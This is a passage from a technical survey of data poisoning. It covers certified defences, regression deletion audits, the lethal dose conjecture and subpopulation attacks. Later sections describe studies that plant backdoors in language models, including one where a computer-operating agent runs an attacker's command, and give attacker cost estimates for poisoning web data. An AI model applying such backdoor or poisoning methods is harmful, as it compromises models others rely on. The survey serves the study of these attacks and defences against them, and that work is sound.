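The bound holds because two training sets that differ in r labels are hard to tell apart once noise is added to both. The denominator is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence that each adversarial flip adds between the two noisy distributions. The numerator grows with the margin of the vote.

Suppose p = 99%. With q = 10%, the formula gives a radius of 0, because one adversarial flip still changes the distribution of noisy labels too much. With q = 40%, the radius is 19, but the classifier has to learn from labels that are wrong 40% of the time. Certifying 100 flips at that noise level requires the losing label's probability to be at most about one in 44 million.

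Nobody could establish such a probability by training models on random samples of the noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues use linear least-squares classifiers, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. This lets them bound p with a formula, which takes little more computation than ordinary classification and makes the certificate certain rather than very probable. The classifier can still handle images if a neural network first extracts features without using the labels.

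Rosenfeld and colleagues' classifier for telling dogs from fish kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an adversary who could push an undefended classifier below 1%. On the digits 1 and 7, its clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% without the defence. Levine and Feizi later certified much larger radii with SS-DPA. Its median on CIFAR-10 was 392 flips, against 175 for label smoothing. For the digits 1 and 7, a specialised version certified every correct prediction against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. Since that is nearly half the labels, almost all the information it used to separate the digits must have come from the unlabelled images.

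### Noise and subsampling together

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each model on a random subsample, as Chen and colleagues did, and may also add noise to its features and labels. The adversary can replace examples but not insert or delete them. Separate limits apply to how many examples it corrupts, how much it changes each one's features and label, and how much it changes the test input. Including changes to the test input lets the framework cover backdoor attacks.

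An f-divergence, such as total variation distance, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Rose and Oprea bound this divergence between the noisy subsamples of the clean and corrupted data, then work out how far the votes could move. The number of possible subsamples is enormous, but Rose and Oprea can group them by how many corrupted examples each contains.

Suppose the adversary has altered 0.2% of the images, and each model trains on 100 images drawn at random with replacement. About 18% of the subsamples contain at least one altered image. Without noise, we have to assume that the adversary controls the vote of every model trained on one of these subsamples. In a two-label vote, a bound using total variation therefore requires the leading label to have more than 68% of the votes. If we add Gaussian noise to the images and the adversary can move each image by at most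 twice the noise's standard deviation, an altered image is only partly distinguishable from the original, and the required share falls to about 63%. Rose and Oprea use sharper divergences but face the same trade-off, because more noise hides larger changes and also makes the images harder to learn from.

They trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and their certificates hold with 99.9% confidence. The noise helped only when the adversary had to keep its changes to each image small. On MNIST, raising the permitted change from 1 to 2 in ℓ2 norm removed nearly all the advantage over subsampling alone. Label noise helped only on tasks with two classes.

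In a backdoor test on the digits 1 and 7, the method kept a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% of the training data poisoned. The defence by Weber and colleagues, which adds noise without subsampling, had only trivial certified accuracy once more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned. But a classifier that always answers "1" would score about 50% at any poisoning rate, so this result is weak evidence of useful protection.

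### Many predictions at once

The certified accuracies above assume that the attacker can corrupt the training set differently for each test input, using the full budget each time. A real attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to use one corrupted dataset for all test inputs. A collective certificate bounds how many predictions in a test set can change under the same corruption.

Suppose three models, each trained on its own part of the data, vote on three images whose correct label is 1:

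| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Image B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Image C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three predictions are correct, but one changed example can overturn any one of them. Counting individual certificates therefore gives a certified accuracy of zero at radius 1. However, changing Model 1 affects only A and C, Model 2 only A and B, and Model 3 only B and C. At least one prediction always stays correct, so the collective certificate guarantees an accuracy of one third.

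*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) derives a tight collective certificate for models trained on random subsamples. An individual certificate is the special case where the test set has one input. Larger test sets require searching for the most damaging combination of changes, and the paper speeds up this search by decomposing the problem.

A collective certificate does not identify which predictions would stay the same under poisoning. It suits an operator who cares about total accuracy, but not a loan applicant who wants to know whether tampering could have changed the decision on their loan. For this reason, Rosenfeld and colleagues prefer individual certificates for loan and parole decisions.

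### Following the training step by step

Voting and smoothing replace the original learner with a different one. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), by Sosnin and colleagues, instead analyses ordinary gradient training of a single neural network. For each parameter, it keeps an interval that contains every value the parameter could have reached under any permitted attack. At each step, it bounds every example's gradient and widens the intervals to cover the worst-case effect of the n examples the adversary may corrupt. A prediction is safe if its label's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other label's highest possible score.

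Suppose each example's gradient for some parameter lies between −1 and 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the adversary may replace 5 examples in a batch of 100. One step can then shift the parameter by up to 0.1 × 5 × 2/100 = 0.01 in either direction. Over 50 steps, this adds up to 0.5, and the true interval is wider still because uncertainty in the parameters makes later gradients uncertain. A batch of 10,000 would make the direct effect a hundred times smaller. AGT therefore often needs large batches and few passes through the data to give a useful bound.

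AGT covers replacement, removal and bounded changes. It assumes that the data order is fixed and that the adversary cannot affect the initial parameters or the training settings. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the method, applies the limit n to each batch rather than to the whole dataset, so its n is not directly comparable with a DPA radius.

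The largest example is a network that steers a car, with four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The convolutional layers come from earlier training that is assumed to be clean, so only the fully connected layers learn from data that might be poisoned. The same approach is used to adapt a smaller network to a rare type of abnormal retinal scan. When about 600 of the 3,000 rare scans in each batch are mislabelled, the certified accuracy falls to that of the network before it saw any of them. In a backdoor test, changes of 0.009 to each pixel bring the certified accuracy below 50%, even when no training data is poisoned.

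On MNIST, AGT beats label smoothing for small numbers of flips but never beats partition aggregation. However, AGT computes its bounds in seconds, while the 3,000-model ensemble takes about 20 hours.

Much of AGT's weakness comes from treating each parameter separately. The n examples that would do the most damage to one parameter are rarely the worst for another, but AGT assumes that the adversary can do both kinds of damage at once. Sosnin and colleagues measured how loose the resulting intervals are on a classifier with ten parameters and 128 training examples, one of which could have a flipped label. The intervals had a total width of about 340 with AGT's fast method and 15 with an exact encoding of the whole training run. The fast method took two seconds and the exact encoding took 54 minutes.

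*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) also encodes the final test, so that a single optimisation problem describes the adversary's choices, every training step and the resulting errors. A solver searches for better attacks while proving upper limits on the damage. When the damage from the best attack found equals the upper limit, that attack is the worst possible and the certificate is exact. The adversary may alter or replace up to n examples, with the initial parameters and data order fixed. The certificate is collective because it limits the total number of errors that one corrupted dataset can cause on a test set.

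This exactness is feasible only for very small problems. The experiments use linear models with 80 to 320 training examples and a time limit of one hour. On one dataset of 100 examples, the solver proves the worst case for up to five label flips. This is a modest gain over brute force, since retraining on every combination of flips is feasible up to about four. Beyond five, the solver still gives a valid bound. Earlier methods that bound training, including AGT, certify an accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments, partly because the datasets are so small.

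### What a certificate costs

The largest proven radii come from ensembles, which store and run hundreds or thousands of models for each prediction. These radii are still small compared with the training set. On CIFAR-10, DPA's best median in the table is nine insertions or deletions (0.018% of the data), at a clean accuracy of 70%. On MNIST, the best is 509 (0.85%). SS-DPA reaches 0.78% on CIFAR-10 with a clean accuracy of 89%, but only if the defender can trust every image, which isn't possible when the images come from unknown websites.

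A small certificate does not prove that a prediction is fragile, because the proof may be loose. DPA, for instance, counts a model's vote as changed whenever an example in its part of the training data changes, even if the model would have voted the same way. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the true radius. If changing 40 examples reverses a prediction, its radius is at most 39.

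## The smallest edit that reverses a result

A conclusion here is anything an analyst draws from a trained model or a fitted equation, such as the label of one input or the sign of a regression coefficient. The smallest edit that reverses a conclusion has size d(S, S'), where S is the given dataset and S' is the nearest dataset that leads to a different conclusion. Any edit that reverses the conclusion gives an upper bound on this distance, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

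### Flipping labels

Gupta and colleagues define the robustness of a dataset, for a given test input, as the fewest training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits every label and gives the input the attacker's chosen label. They leave the training procedure out of the definition because their attacker doesn't know it. To make a particular classifier fit every label, the attacker flips exactly the labels it gets wrong, so robustness is the fewest mistakes on the original labels among linear classifiers that give the input the chosen label.

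Deciding whether robustness is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to choose the fewest nodes in a network so that every link touches a chosen node. Each node becomes a training point with the label −1, and each link becomes a training point with the label +1. The test input is built so that giving it the label −1 requires flipping the label of at least one end of every link. This construction only works if the classifier's score has no constant term, but the conclusion also holds with one. If the test input has a feature that no training point has, a classifier can give it either label without changing its predictions on the training points. The task is then to find the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, which is NP-hard.

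Gupta and colleagues therefore compute two bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, solve each part exactly with an integer-programming solver, and add the results. The sum cannot exceed the true robustness, because any classifier makes at least the minimum number of mistakes on each part. For the upper bound, they force the chosen label as Balcan and colleagues do, by adding many copies of the test input, then train an ordinary linear classifier and count its mistakes on the original data.

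In one example, the test input is a handwritten 0, and the training set contains about 1,400 images of 0s and 4s. If the attacker relabels just two of the 0s as 4s, a linear classifier can fit all the labels and classify the test image as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound on the number of flips needed to change a prediction ranges from about 1% of the labels, for these digits, to 32%, for a set of loan records. The lower bounds are much weaker, averaging less than one flip on 11 of the 15 datasets.

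Neither bound applies directly to a particular learner. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels behind their upper bound and retrained, the model predicted the chosen label for only 17% of the digit images and 33% of the inputs in a census dataset. A learner may also change its prediction after far fewer flips than the definition suggests. Suppose H contains only two hypotheses, one that labels x as 1 and makes 4 mistakes, and one that labels it 0 and makes 30. The robustness against the label 0 is 30, but 14 well-chosen flips change the mistake counts to 18 and 16, and ERM switches its answer. On 6,920 sentences from film reviews, a rival method with access to the victim's model flipped 67 labels on average and got the chosen label 61% of the time, while Gupta and colleagues' upper bound for the same data averages 1,758.

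### Deleting records

In a deletion audit, an analyst looks for the fewest records whose removal reverses a conclusion. If an adversary inserted up to k false records, removing them restores the clean dataset, so a conclusion that survives every deletion of up to k records also holds on the clean data. The audit does not cover records that an adversary withheld, such as a clinic's failed treatments, because the analyst cannot put them back. It also does not protect against future insertions. One new record can move a least-squares slope arbitrarily far, so the slope's breakdown point is close to zero in a large dataset.

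Trying every subset is hopeless. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, calculate that testing every set of 16 records out of 16,500 would take over 10^46 years at one second per set. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, replace the search with a calculation:

1. Give every record a weight of 1 and fit the model.
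2. Calculate how fast the estimate changes as each record's weight changes. This rate is the record's influence score.
3. Sort the scores. Deleting a record takes its weight from 1 to 0, so it should lower the estimate by roughly its score, and deleting several records should lower it by roughly the sum.
4. Remove the records with the largest scores and refit the model.

The scores are approximate but the refit is exact, so if the refit reverses the result, the size of that edit is an upper bound on the size of the smallest edit that would. The method works for most standard estimators, including least squares and maximum likelihood.

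Broderick and colleagues applied this method to seven randomised trials of microcredit. The largest, in Mexico, covered about 16,500 households. On the full data, the estimated effect of access to loans on household profit was −$4.55 every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one household (0.006% of the data) changed the estimate to +$0.40. Removing 15 households (0.09%) changed it to +$7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant gain.

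The original estimate was within one standard error of zero, so a change of sign means little by itself. It is more surprising that removing 15 households can change the result from "no clear effect" to a significant gain. Much of the original uncertainty also came from one household, since removing it reduced the standard error to 3.19 and the estimated variance by about 70%.

### A regression with seven papayas

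Suppose the newcomer to the papaya island now scores both softness and taste, and has recorded five papayas: (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1) and (10, 7). The least-squares line has a slope of 0.44, so softer papayas seem to taste better. Removing (10, 7) changes the slope to −1, because the other four points lie exactly on a line.

The influence approximation does not predict this reversal. A record's score is its distance from the mean softness times its residual, divided by the sum of squared distances from the mean. For (10, 7), this is 6 × 0.96/50, or about 0.115, so the approximation predicts that deleting the record would lower the slope only to 0.32. All the positive scores add up to 0.134, so it also predicts that no set of deletions can reverse the slope.

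The error comes from the record's leverage h, which measures how strongly the record pulls the line towards itself and is 0.92 here. Deleting a record changes the slope by exactly its score divided by 1 − h. In this case that is 0.115/0.08 = 1.44, which takes the slope from 0.44 to −1. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the scores can miss even the single most influential record because they omit this factor.

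Correcting for leverage does not solve the problem when records mask each other. Suppose the newcomer finds a second papaya at (10, 7), and then a hard, tasteless one at (1, 0):

| Data | Slope | Without one (10, 7) | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five papayas | 0.44 | −1 | – |
| Six, with a second (10, 7) | 0.50 | 0.44 | −1 |
| Seven, with (1, 0) as well | 0.57 | 0.53 | −0.29 |

With six papayas, removing one copy of (10, 7) lowers the slope by only 0.06, because the other copy keeps the fitted line close to that point. Removing both lowers it by 1.5, 25 times as much. For c identical records with leverage h, *Most Influential Subset Selection* gives the ratio between the effect of removing all c and the effect of removing one as c(1 − h)/(1 − ch), which grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. Here c = 2 and h is about 0.48.

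A greedy search removes the record with the largest effect, refits the line and repeats. This handles some masking, because refitting reveals effects that another record had hidden. But with seven papayas, the search first removes (1, 0), which lowers the slope by 0.07, while removing one copy of (10, 7) lowers it by only 0.04. It must then remove both copies of (10, 7) to reverse the slope. Because the search never puts a record back, it makes three deletions when two would have been enough.

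Huang and colleagues found that greedy removal with exact refitting was the only method to pass all their tests, which covered cases where deleting less than 1% of the data reverses the sign. It can remove far more data than necessary when the smallest sufficient set is a large share of the data. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, studied house prices in 506 Boston census tracts. Greedy removal discarded 90% of the tracts to cancel the apparent effect of zoning land for large lots, controlling for crime. Moitra and Rohatgi canceled it by removing only 27%, which were exactly the tracts with any such zoning.

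### Exact and certified audits

Greedy removal and influence scores give only upper bounds on how much data must be removed to reverse a result, so neither can show that the result is robust. In the Boston example, Moitra and Rohatgi also proved that a reversal requires removing at least 8% of the data. They allow fractional deletions, in which a record keeps any weight between 0 and 1. Once the regression coefficients are fixed, finding the best weights is a linear program, so they can search over coefficients instead of subsets. This works for two or three variables but quickly becomes too slow with more.

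*Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) gives an exact solution when the only variable is a yes-or-no treatment. The slope is then the mean outcome of the treated minus that of the untreated. Removing the highest outcomes among the treated and the lowest among the untreated lowers it most, so the algorithm only has to try each way of dividing k deletions between the two groups. For the seven microcredit trials, the smallest sets that reverse the sign contain between 1 and 15 households. Greedy removal had found sets of the same sizes, while influence scores had found sets one household too large in two trials.

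For regressions with many variables, Freund and Hopkins use a general-purpose optimiser, which often finds smaller sets but cannot prove that they are the smallest. These sets refuted two published claims of robustness that relied on treating the upper bound from influence scores as a minimum. A study of incarceration in the American South after Jim Crow reported that reversing its result would require removing at least 19% of the data, but Freund and Hopkins reversed it by removing less than 6%. For a study of political freedom and reported economic growth, the figure fell from about 5% to 2.8%.

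Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, supplied the missing lower bound for the growth study, which has 209 variables. They split the effect of a deletion into a sum of per-record effects and a correction for interactions between records, then bounded both parts over all sets of a given size. Categorical variables such as country need separate treatment, because deleting every record in a category can leave its coefficient undefined.

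| Regression | Records | Smallest set found | Proved minimum | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit, Mexico | 16,560 | 1 | 1 | Freund and Hopkins |
| Microcredit, Mongolia | 961 | 15 | 15 | Freund and Hopkins |
| Political freedom and growth | 3,895 | 110 | 29 | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
| Cash transfers, one regression | 10,368 | 555 | 178 | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
| Oregon health insurance, one outcome | 21,881 | 72 | 21 | Rubinstein and Hopkins |
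| Incarceration | 504 | 28 | None | – |

The growth result could therefore depend on as little as 0.7% of the data, but no less.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding the k records whose deletion lowers a regression slope the most. It first subtracts from each variable what the intercept and controls predict. If x is the adjusted regressor and r the residual, deleting a set lowers the slope by the sum of xr over the deleted records, divided by the sum of x² over the remaining ones. The algorithm starts with a guess η for this ratio and gives each record the score xr + ηx². It then selects the k records with the highest scores, calculates their true ratio, and uses that as the next η. When the set stops changing, it is optimal. This typically takes three rounds, and choosing 100,000 records out of a million takes less than 0.2 seconds.

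The answer is exact only if the adjustments for the intercept and controls stay fixed after the deletion. Recomputing them can change the sign of the slope. With five papayas, removing the point (10, 7) gives a slope of +0.03 if the adjustment stays fixed, but −1 after a full refit.

### Fragile evidence or a small effect

Broderick and colleagues show that deleting a small set of influential points can reverse a conclusion even when the model is correctly specified and the data contain no outliers. Let Δ be the change needed to reverse the conclusion, and let σ be the noise, scaled so that the standard error is σ/√n. Their approximation predicts a reversal when Δ/σ is below a threshold that depends on the share of data deleted and the distribution of the influence scores. A significance test compares Δ with σ/√n, which shrinks as the dataset grows, while the deletion threshold approaches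 a fixed value.

For example, an estimate with Δ/σ = 0.02 from 40,000 records is four standard errors from zero. If the influence scores follow a normal distribution, deleting the most influential 1% of records shifts the estimate by about 0.027σ, enough to reverse its sign. There is strong evidence that the effect exists in the sampled population, but the effect is small compared with the noise.

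Broderick and colleagues advise treating such results as less likely to hold in populations that differ somewhat from the one studied, rather than discarding them. Freund and Hopkins add that the effect may be real but driven by a small part of the population, which a policymaker would want to know. Some findings are much less sensitive, including several that Broderick and colleagues report held up after removing 5% or even 10% of the data.

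The deleted set is also the worst of a very large number of possible sets, so it will look influential even in ordinary data. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) proposes a significance test that accounts for this search. The test takes the largest influence in each of many blocks of data, fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima, and uses it to calculate how unusual the observed influence is. In an illustration with one high-leverage record, the p-value is 0.04.

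This test can help a researcher decide whether to investigate a few records, but it does not rule out poisoning. An adversary can insert records that look ordinary, and if removing 15 records reverses a result, 15 false records could have produced it.

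## Whether the budget is a number or a share

A budget of 1% allows ten corrupted examples in a training set of 1,000 and ten million in a set of a billion. Some adversaries do control a fixed share of the data. If a company divides its labelling evenly among 100 workers, a bribed worker controls 1% of the labels, whatever the size of the dataset. But someone who writes false web pages can produce only a limited number, whether the crawler collects a million other pages or a billion. This adversary has a fixed budget of k examples, so its share η = k/n falls as the dataset size n grows.

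Most of the theorems use the share η, and they imply that a fixed k becomes harmless with enough data. With 250 false examples among 100 million, for instance, ERM's average error under nasty noise is at most about 2η, or 0.0005%. Gao and colleagues similarly show that under targeted poisoning, every class of finite VC dimension remains learnable when η shrinks to zero. But experiments on language models have found attacks against which more clean data gives almost no protection.

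### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. For an input x, let n₀ be the fewest clean examples from which some learner predicts the label of x correctly with a set probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that in a training set of n examples, an adversary who knows the clean distribution needs only n/n₀ insertions and deletions, up to a constant factor, to reduce any learner to guessing on x, except learners that ignore the data, such as one that always answers 0. If so, the tolerable share is about 1/n₀, whatever the size of the dataset.

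On the island with 200 equally common, unrelated kinds of papaya, the newcomer has to taste about 200 papayas on average to meet a given kind once, so n₀ is of order 200. The targeted attack on ERM there replaced all 500 or so examples of one kind among 100,000, which is about n/n₀ replacements. With ten million examples, the adversary would have to replace 50,000. If it could still replace only 500, it would corrupt 1% of the examples of that kind, which would not change the result of a majority vote.

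Partition aggregation can get close to n/n₀, because the training set supports about n/n₀ good models and the certificate grows with their number. If the conjecture is right, no other defence does better by more than a constant factor, and the way to improve certificates is to find learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on randomly altered copies of the images, so that each model needed fewer originals to reach the same accuracy. The vote could then withstand roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on German traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

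They prove the conjecture for pure memorisation, as in the island example, and for a task in which the learner already knows which images belong together and only has to name the k groups. This second task takes on the order of k clean examples, and an adversary can prevent the learner from succeeding by corrupting a share of order 1/k. They also study k classes that form Gaussian clouds around unknown centres. Let Δ be a quantity between 0 and 1 that is small when x is almost equally close to two centres. The learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ clean examples, and a poisoned share of order Δ/k is enough to defeat it. Because k/Δ is only a lower bound, the two results need not match when Δ is small.

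When labels are noisy, the number of flips an adversary needs is not proportional to n/n₀. Suppose a single input has the label 1 with probability 51%. A learner needs about 4,100 clean examples to identify the more common label with 90% confidence, so n/n₀ is about 240 in a dataset of a million. But the 1s lead by about 20,000, so an adversary has to flip about 10,000 labels to reverse the majority. If the probability is 50.1% and the dataset has 100 million examples, n/n₀ is still about 240, but the adversary needs about 100,000 flips. The ratio of flips to n/n₀ grows without limit as the probability approaches 50%, so no fixed constant makes the conjecture true for all noisy labels.

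The conjecture also concerns one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the effect of attacks on overall accuracy, because it allows different poison for each test input, as an individual certificate does.

### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested directly whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters. They trained language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. The documents were meant to install a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

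The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, to vary the amount of clean data without changing the model size. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

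To measure success, they compared the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250 or 500, it succeeded at every size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. If the share had been decisive, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many documents as the smallest:

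| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples. For a different backdoor in the open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, they fitted an equation in which the required number grows like log log n. For 80% success, it gives about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about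 34 among 100,000. They caution that other equations could fit the same data.

None of this refutes the lethal dose conjecture, because the conjecture is about the best possible defence and these models were trained in the ordinary way. A vote among 501 models, each trained on a separate part of the documents, would withstand 250 insertions if all the models agreed. But each model would receive only about half a billion of the 260 billion tokens, enough by the same rule for 26 million parameters. For a capable language model n₀ is very large, so n/n₀ is small even when n is the size of the web.

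The researchers acknowledge that they tested only a few simple behaviours and did not establish whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a small simulation of that training, examples that discouraged the unwanted behaviour removed most or all of the effect. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that the study makes data theft more plausible but does not demonstrate it. The trade press has nevertheless turned the number into a general rule. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, reports that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model.

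### How far the number carries over

Work from 2026 supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, at least in fine-tuning, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs that tried to install a hidden action in a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The share did not predict the outcome, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which trains a small add-on to a model, 23 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 90%.

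Part of this variation comes from the training settings. Souly and colleagues raised the threshold for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 examples to 90 by lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the model. The complexity of the trigger also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tests rules that require several phrases to appear together. With nine phrases, some runs had not learned the rule after 10,000 examples, and with ten, most had not. *ToxScreen* (2026) finds no regular pattern across models. Models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters learned a backdoor that changed the sentiment of the output, but those with 7 and 70 billion did not.

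Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer runs an attacker's command. They poisoned only the initial training data, then trained the models into agents on clean data. With 0.1% of the initial data poisoned, the more effective of their two triggers worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and on 93% for one with 4 billion. So later training on clean data does not always remove a backdoor. For the weaker trigger, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced success from 20% to 1.4%, in a single run. The gibberish study used a tenth as many poisoned documents and found a far stronger effect. Every model here trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and the experiment cannot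 separate their effects.

### Inputs that clean data do not contain

One possible explanation for the near-constant number is that clean data contain almost no inputs with the trigger, so adding clean data does not counteract the poison. Suppose an adversary adds 250 tasty papayas with blue stickers to the dataset, all labeled 0, and the learner gives every stickered papaya the majority label among stickered training examples. If no clean papaya has a sticker, the learner will label stickered papayas 0 however large the dataset is. If one clean papaya in a million has a sticker, a dataset of ten million contains only about ten correctly labeled stickered papayas, and the learner still outputs 0. A dataset of a billion contains about 1,000, which outnumber the 250 poisoned ones, so the attack fails. The required number of poisoned points should therefore grow with the dataset when the trigger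 occurs naturally, but Souly and colleagues did not vary how often it occurs in clean data.

They suggest that larger models may need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number also stayed nearly constant when they increased the clean data for a model of fixed size. The missing-contradiction hypothesis fits this result better, but it does not explain why 100 documents failed, since the papaya learner would need only one. It also does not explain why a backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean data without the trigger. The model uses the same parameters for all inputs, so training on clean examples can affect its response to a trigger they do not contain.

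*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) shows another limit in a solvable model. The adversary shifts a share π of one class by a distance α in a chosen direction (the trigger) and gives those examples the other class's label. If the classifier can only draw a straight boundary, the attack's success depends on πα². If it can also learn a new feature that detects the shift, success depends on πα⁴. When the share is 100 times smaller, the adversary therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second. For a trigger of fixed strength, the share still matters, even when the trigger almost never appears in clean data. Adding clean data leaves the poison's effect intact only if the model can respond to the trigger without changing its other predictions.

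Guarantees averaged over the clean distribution D provide little assurance about triggered inputs. Let p be the probability that an input drawn from D contains the trigger. A predictor that is wrong on exactly these inputs has a test error of p. If p is one in a billion, the predictor can fail every time the trigger appears and still satisfy a guarantee that the test error is below one in a million. Multigroup robustness would not help either if the only training examples in the triggered group were poisoned.

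Accuracy tests miss the backdoor for the same reason. In Seddik and Seddik's model, poisoning a share π of the data changes clean accuracy only by order π², so a share of 0.1% has an effect of about one in a million, up to a constant. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks before later training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

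The share matters again when an adversary wants to lower a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much harder clean text became to predict after they corrupted part of the training data. The damage was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that changed with model size and training time. A fixed amount of this kind of poison therefore does less harm as the dataset grows.

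### Attempts to poison the web

Futurism describes Poison Fountain, a public project launched in January 2026 to feed web crawlers data meant to damage AI models. Its members reportedly work for major US AI companies. Because the project aims to cause general damage, the measurements by Halder and colleagues suggest that it would need to supply a substantial share of the training data. Its effect on any model is unknown.

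A Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The group reportedly got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who invented a ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists and found chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. This speed suggests that the chatbots looked up the page while answering, since training a new model takes much longer. Search summaries can also draw on pages looked up at the time of the search, so neither case shows that false pages changed a trained model.

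Most false text would probably never reach a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated adding comments to web pages and followed them through the steps that prepare training data. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction preserved 72% of the inserted ones, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page attempted, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. This adversary's fixed budget is the number of pages attempted, and stricter filtering reduces how many poisoned documents get through.

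## Attacks on one subpopulation

Unlike a backdoor attack, an attack on a subpopulation causes errors on inputs that the attacker has not altered. In the version that Jagielski and colleagues introduced in 2020 and published in 2021, the adversary picks a group C and inserts false examples into the training data so that the model misclassifies members of C but treats everyone else as before. The adversary doesn't need to know which members of C will appear at test time.

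### Target damage and collateral damage

Let h be the predictor trained on the clean dataset S, and h' the one trained on the corrupted dataset S'. The attack has two measures:

- Target damage is the rise in error inside the group, Pr[h'(x) ≠ y | x ∈ C] − Pr[h(x) ≠ y | x ∈ C].
- Collateral damage is the same difference for inputs outside C.

The adversary wants to cause high target damage and almost no collateral damage with a few insertions. This is a targeted attack if C contains a single input and an attack on overall accuracy if C contains every input. For a group that is 1% of the population, a target damage of 50 percentage points raises the overall error by only half a point, which someone monitoring average accuracy would probably miss. *Spattack* (2025) applies the same two aims to recommender systems, where the attacker may want to avoid users who are especially sensitive to unexpected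 recommendations.

Jagielski and colleagues give the adversary a separate dataset from the same distribution as the training data, and two ways of using it to pick out a group. FeatureMatch selects the examples that share certain annotations, such as race, sex and level of education. ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The adversary trains its own neural network and clusters the examples by the network's internal representations of them. It usually makes 100 clusters and attacks one.

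In the simplest attack, the adversary takes examples of the group from their own dataset, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. The poisoning rate α is the number of added examples divided by the number of genuine group members in the training set.

### What the attack achieved

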